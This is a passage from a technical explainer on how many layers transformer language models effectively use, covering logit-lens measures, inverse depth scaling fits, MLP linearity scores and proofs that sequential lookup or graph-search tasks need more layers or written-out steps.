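| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| 2 to 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 98% |

Attention in layer 2 fetches the fact from "Eiffel Tower". Layers 3 to 6 do not change any of the three numbers. Layer 7 adds the stored fact to the score for "Paris". Layer 8 raises that score by 1 and lowers the other score by 1, whatever its input. A later token reads the stored fact in layer 4 and uses nothing else from this token.

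| Measure | Layer |
|---|---|
| First layer after which a fitted lens can give "Paris" | 2 |
| Last layer that changes a later layer's update | 2 |
| Last layer that affects a later token | 2 |
| Settling layer under the logit lens | 7 |
| Last layer that affects this token's prediction | 8 |

Every row is correct, but three make the token look shallow and two make it look deep. The example also reproduces the pattern Csordás and colleagues found. Skipping either layer 2 or layer 7 lowers the probability of "Paris" to 50%, so the two layers matter equally for the prediction, but only layer 2 affects what later layers do.

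Ranking layers by the size of their update relative to the state it changes gives yet another order. The update is twice as long as the state in layer 2, 0.89 times as long in layer 7, and 0.24 times as long in layer 8. By this measure, layer 7 would seem less than half as important as layer 2.

Experiments on real models can separate some of these effects. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) switched off attention or the MLPs from a chosen layer onward in the 24-layer Pythia-410M. When they switched off attention at all positions before the last one, starting at a later layer generally changed the predictions at those positions less, as expected, because it removed fewer updates. More usefully, the effect of changing the starting layer differed between two tokens in the same prompt, "recognition" and "symbolic".

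At the last token, switching off the MLPs from an early layer onward lowered the rank of the model's original top choice by several orders of magnitude, while switching off attention lowered it far less. So a token may need little more context but still need a lot of processing. Nishikawa and colleagues report results for only two prompts and don't calculate an exact depth for any token.

In the family-relations test, the right answer could be read from the reasoning model Phi-4-Reasoning before its prediction settled. For chains of ten relations, the logit lens gave the right answer in up to half of the stories at middle layers, but accuracy fell to about 10% at the final layer. There the top token was often a row of underscores, like a blank in a form. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model was trained on. These tokens would count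 as deep if judged by their settling layer, although the last layers had replaced a correct answer with a blank.

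## Why many layers behave alike and what extra depth adds

Measures of effective depth disagree even about a single token, so a different kind of evidence is useful. Comparing models with different numbers of layers shows how fast loss falls with depth, which gives a clue to what the added layers do. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) uses this rate to compare three accounts of their role.

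| Account | What an added layer does | How loss falls with the number of layers, L |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Computes something new from earlier results | Depends on the data |
| Smooth path | Lets the model follow the same curve in finer steps | About 1/L³ after full training |
| Averaging | Adds another noisy estimate of the same correction | About 1/L |

The last column covers only the part of the loss that depth can remove. Composition has no fixed rate because the gain from a fifth layer, for example, depends on how many predictions need a fifth step.

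### Where the rates come from

For averaging, suppose the ideal total update is u, and each of L layers adds (u + eₗ)/L, where eₗ is that layer's error. The final state is then off by the average of the errors. If the errors are independent, average zero and have a mean squared length of σ²,

E‖(1/L) Σₗ eₗ‖² = Lσ²/L² = σ²/L

Near its minimum, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the final state, so it also falls as 1/L, halving when the number of layers L doubles.

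If L layers follow a smooth curve, each covers 1/L of it in a straight line, with an error of about 1/L². If these errors point in unrelated directions, they add up to about √L/L² = 1/L^1.5. The loss scales with the square of the total error, or about 1/L³, so doubling the layers would cut it to an eighth. If the errors all point the same way, they add up to about 1/L, the loss scales as 1/L², and doubling the layers would cut it to a quarter.

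### The fit to language models

Liu and colleagues took about 200 published results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to measure how loss depends on model size and training data. They fitted

loss = a/w^α + b/L^β + c/D^γ + E

where w is the width of the hidden states, D is the amount of training text and E is the loss that no model can remove. The depth exponent β came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when they left the first and last layers out of the count. The fitted formula was off by 0.4% on average.

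An exponent of 3 is far outside this range, but the fit is indirect evidence. The deeper Chinchilla models are also wider, so the fit has to separate the effects of depth and width. The researchers also left out the 40 results with the highest loss, mostly from early in training, because they didn't follow the same power law.

Training models of equal width and different depth would be a cleaner test. Fahim and Karim (2026) did this with small models in *The Depth Delusion* and found that adding layers eventually hurt. At a width of 512, the loss was 3.543 with 8 layers, 3.435 with 16, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. They think the earliest layers of a deep model receive too weak a training signal. But they used one random seed and the same peak learning rate for every model, and deeper models may need a different rate. The loss also improved from 24 to 32 layers, which doesn't fit a simple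 depth limit. The result is a reminder that extra layers help only if training can use them, but it is weak evidence against 1/L.

The hidden states give a second kind of evidence. In the 24-layer Pythia-410m, Liu and colleagues found that the first and last layers turned the state by almost 90°, while most middle layers each turned it by about 26°. This held for 99.6% of tokens. The rest, which hardly changed in the middle layers, were mainly the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers turned the state by smaller angles, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

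The researchers take this as evidence against composition. If each layer handled a new level of abstraction, they argue, simple tokens would stop changing early, and a deeper model would keep the early layers of a shallower one and add new layers after them. The angles are only indirect evidence, though, because a small change in the state's direction can still add an important new result.

Updates from neighbouring layers were also nearly perpendicular. They would be nearly parallel on a smooth path, so this counts against the smooth-path account. It doesn't favour averaging over composition, because layers that compute unrelated things would also produce perpendicular updates. Averaging fits only if each layer's error is much larger than the part of the update it shares with the others. For example, if every error is three times as long as the shared part, u, two updates are 84° apart,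 and the average of 24 updates still has an error of 3/√24 ≈ 0.61 times the length of u.

### Small networks that imitate a known one

Liu and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a larger one, the teacher, to see what each account looks like in practice. The teacher had 128 layers, and the smaller networks had 6 to 48. All were stacks of MLPs without attention, in which each MLP added its output to a running state of 32 numbers.

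In one version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so its state followed a smooth path. The imitators' depth exponent was close to 1 early in training and rose to about 3 by the end, as the derivation predicts. When the teacher's output probabilities were sharply peaked, training was slower and the exponent was still close to 1 at the end.

In the other version, every teacher layer had its own random weights, so the teacher's state moved more like a random walk. The exponent was close to 1 whether or not the outputs were peaked. The imitators' updates were also even across layers, shrank as 1/L and were nearly at right angles to each other, much like those of language models.

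This match is the main argument for averaging. The exponent alone would not be enough evidence, because an undertrained network on a smooth path also gives an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude other mechanisms with the same exponent and similar hidden states.

Error proportional to 1/L is also consistent with a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers do different jobs and averaging happens within each group. With G groups of L/G layers, each group's squared error is σ²/(L/G) = Gσ²/L. If the groups' errors are independent and add up, the total is G²σ²/L, which is still proportional to 1/L. We therefore can't infer from the exponent how many different steps a model carries out in sequence.

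An experiment on Pythia-12B suggests that its layers form at least two groups with different roles. The researchers corrupted the name in "The Space Needle is in downtown" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring a state brought back the prediction in two groups of layers. The researchers interpret the earlier group as retrieving information about the Space Needle and the later one as extracting the city.

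Results from earlier sections also conflict with pure averaging. Running ten layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel raised perplexity by half, which would not happen if all layers independently estimated the same correction. Kim and Lim also found that neighbouring layers depend strongly on each other. The attention-free MLPs that NVIDIA merged fit the averaging explanation better.

### Nonlinear attention as a possible cause

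Averaging helps only to the extent that layers make different errors. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, derive an exact formula for a simplified transformer whose output is the average of its layers' predictions:

loss = C + (A − C)/L

Here A is the average squared error of a single layer, and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. If A = 1 and C = 0.2, the loss is 1 with one layer, 0.4 with four and 0.25 with sixteen, and it never falls below 0.2. The formula gives a 1/L decline only if A and C settle at constant values as the model gets deeper, which they did in the experiments.

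The main task was to find the two context tokens most similar to a new token and average the numbers attached to them. With linear attention, which uses the query-key scores without softmax, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, the loss kept falling as layers were added, with a fitted exponent close to 1, towards a much lower limit (1.27 against 23.1 in one setting).

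Linear attention can't fully ignore irrelevant tokens. Softmax attention can concentrate on a few tokens, but one softmax layer can't split its attention exactly equally between the right two tokens in every context. Layers with different weights fail in different contexts, so combining them helps. A one-layer model was slightly more accurate than a 256-layer model in the easiest contexts, but much less accurate in the hardest.

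The 1/L decline appeared when a single layer could only approximate the answer. When the task was to copy the number from a single matching token, one softmax layer solved it and more layers didn't improve the result, so softmax alone doesn't produce the decline.

The experiment also had averaging built in, because every layer read the same unchanging context. When Peng and colleagues let the layers update the context, as a real transformer does, the loss still fell roughly as 1/L for averaging two tokens, but for averaging sixteen it stopped improving after a few layers. Liu and colleagues found the same exponent in networks without attention, so nonlinear attention is only one of several possible causes.

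### Similar updates from different MLPs

Layers that turn the state by similar angles may still process it very differently. The table gives the R² of the best linear map for every MLP in the three models Whipp tested, using about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per MLP.

| MLP | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
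| 4 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

(A larger sample put GPT-2's eleventh MLP at 0.74, the figure given earlier.)

In Pythia and llama-160m, the linearity scores vary sharply across the first four MLPs, then change gradually up to the eleventh. This would fit a group of middle layers with similar roles, with more specialised layers before and after them. However, two MLPs can be equally linear without doing the same thing.

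Whipp argues that training rather than architecture determines how linear an MLP is. The main evidence is a comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, in which replacing the second MLP with its linear map raised perplexity by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia. The models match in size and activation function, but Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so its MLPs receive different inputs. This architectural difference could account for some of the gap.

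The range within GPT-2 is better evidence, because its twelve MLPs differ this much despite having the same design. Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made layer updates more linear, so training can change linearity. To measure how much of the linearity is learned, one could score the same MLPs before, during and after training, or train one architecture several times from different random initial weights.

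Whipp also tested whether the nonlinear part has a simple form. He added a small set of products of input features to each linear map, which typically raised R² by less than 0.01 and never by more than about 0.13. The gain was unrelated to how much variance the linear map left unexplained (correlation 0.004). In llama-160m's fifth MLP, the linear map left 61% of the variance unexplained, and adding the products explained only 0.4 percentage points more. Most of what these MLPs do beyond a linear map is therefore more complex than multiplying a few pairs of features.

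### Tasks that need layers in sequence

Even layers that all do the same thing may have to run one after another. Suppose each layer halves the error left by the one before. Ten layers then reduce the error about a thousandfold, while averaging ten independent estimates made in parallel reduces it only by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2.

Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, construct a linear-attention transformer whose layers similarly carry out successive steps of an iterative equation solver. It predicts the next vector in a sequence where each vector is an unknown matrix times the previous one, plus noise. For a sequence of length T, about log T layers are enough to reduce the squared error to about (log T)/T. The researchers also prove that a class of single-layer models, with some weights fixed to simplify the proof, has an error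 that stays above some positive value however long the sequence is.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a more general separation between shallow and deep models. Their task is a chain of L lookups, each of which needs the previous answer:

i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L−1})

The prompt contains a table for each function f, in reverse order, followed by the values w. Because attention is causal, the model processes each table without information about which entry it will look up, so the lookups have to happen one after another.

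Let H be the number of attention heads per layer, d the size of each head's vectors, p the number of bits per entry and n the length of the prompt. For a fixed L and a long enough prompt, no transformer with L layers can solve every case of the task if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

With one more layer, a model whose size grows only as a power of log n can solve it. The proof applies to models with causal attention and doesn't rely on any conjecture.

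The limit comes from how much information attention can move between tokens in each layer, so larger MLPs can't get around it. For the same reason, the limit doesn't show how many MLPs must run in sequence, and it is compatible with merging MLPs in layers without attention.

The theorem applies only to enormous prompts. A layer with 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers has Hdp = 65,536. Even for a one-layer model, the prompt would need at least 65,536¹⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, tokens. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) therefore uses the theorem to explain why sequential tasks are hard rather than to predict when real models fail. For ordinary chained questions, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that longer chains required more layers, but it appeared to be an open question whether a similar limit can be proved for such questions.

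Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove a gap between one-layer and two-layer models that applies at smaller sizes. The task is depth-first search, which follows the connections in a network and backs up at dead ends. For a network of N nodes, a one-layer model needs a size (heads × width × precision) that grows as N², while a two-layer model needs only about N log N. With 1,000 nodes and ignoring constant factors, those sizes are one million and about ten thousand. Ma and Sojoudi checked their proofs in the proof language Lean.

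More layers let the model look further ahead before choosing a branch. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 2 steps for three layers and 129 for ten. This result comes from a construction, so it shows that k layers are enough but doesn't rule out doing the same with fewer.

### How writing out steps adds sequential computation

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes the number of layers as a basic limit on how well a model can, in one pass, track something that changes repeatedly. But if the model writes an intermediate result as a token, the next pass starts with that token at the first layer, and every layer can use it.

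In the chain of lookups, the model can write i₁, use it to find i₂, write that, and so on. Chen and colleagues prove that a small one-layer transformer can solve the task this way in L written steps. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) describes a more general result, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can use T written steps to simulate any Boolean circuit of size T (a network of T simple logical operations).

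A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens can run up to 3,200 layers in sequence. But each written token carries at most 17 bits of information, because it is one choice from a vocabulary of 128,000, while a hidden state has thousands of entries. Later tokens can also attend to earlier hidden states, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced.

Small improvements from extra layers can matter a lot in a long solution. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it gets an entire 100-step solution right 37% of the time. Halving the error rate per step raises that to 61%.
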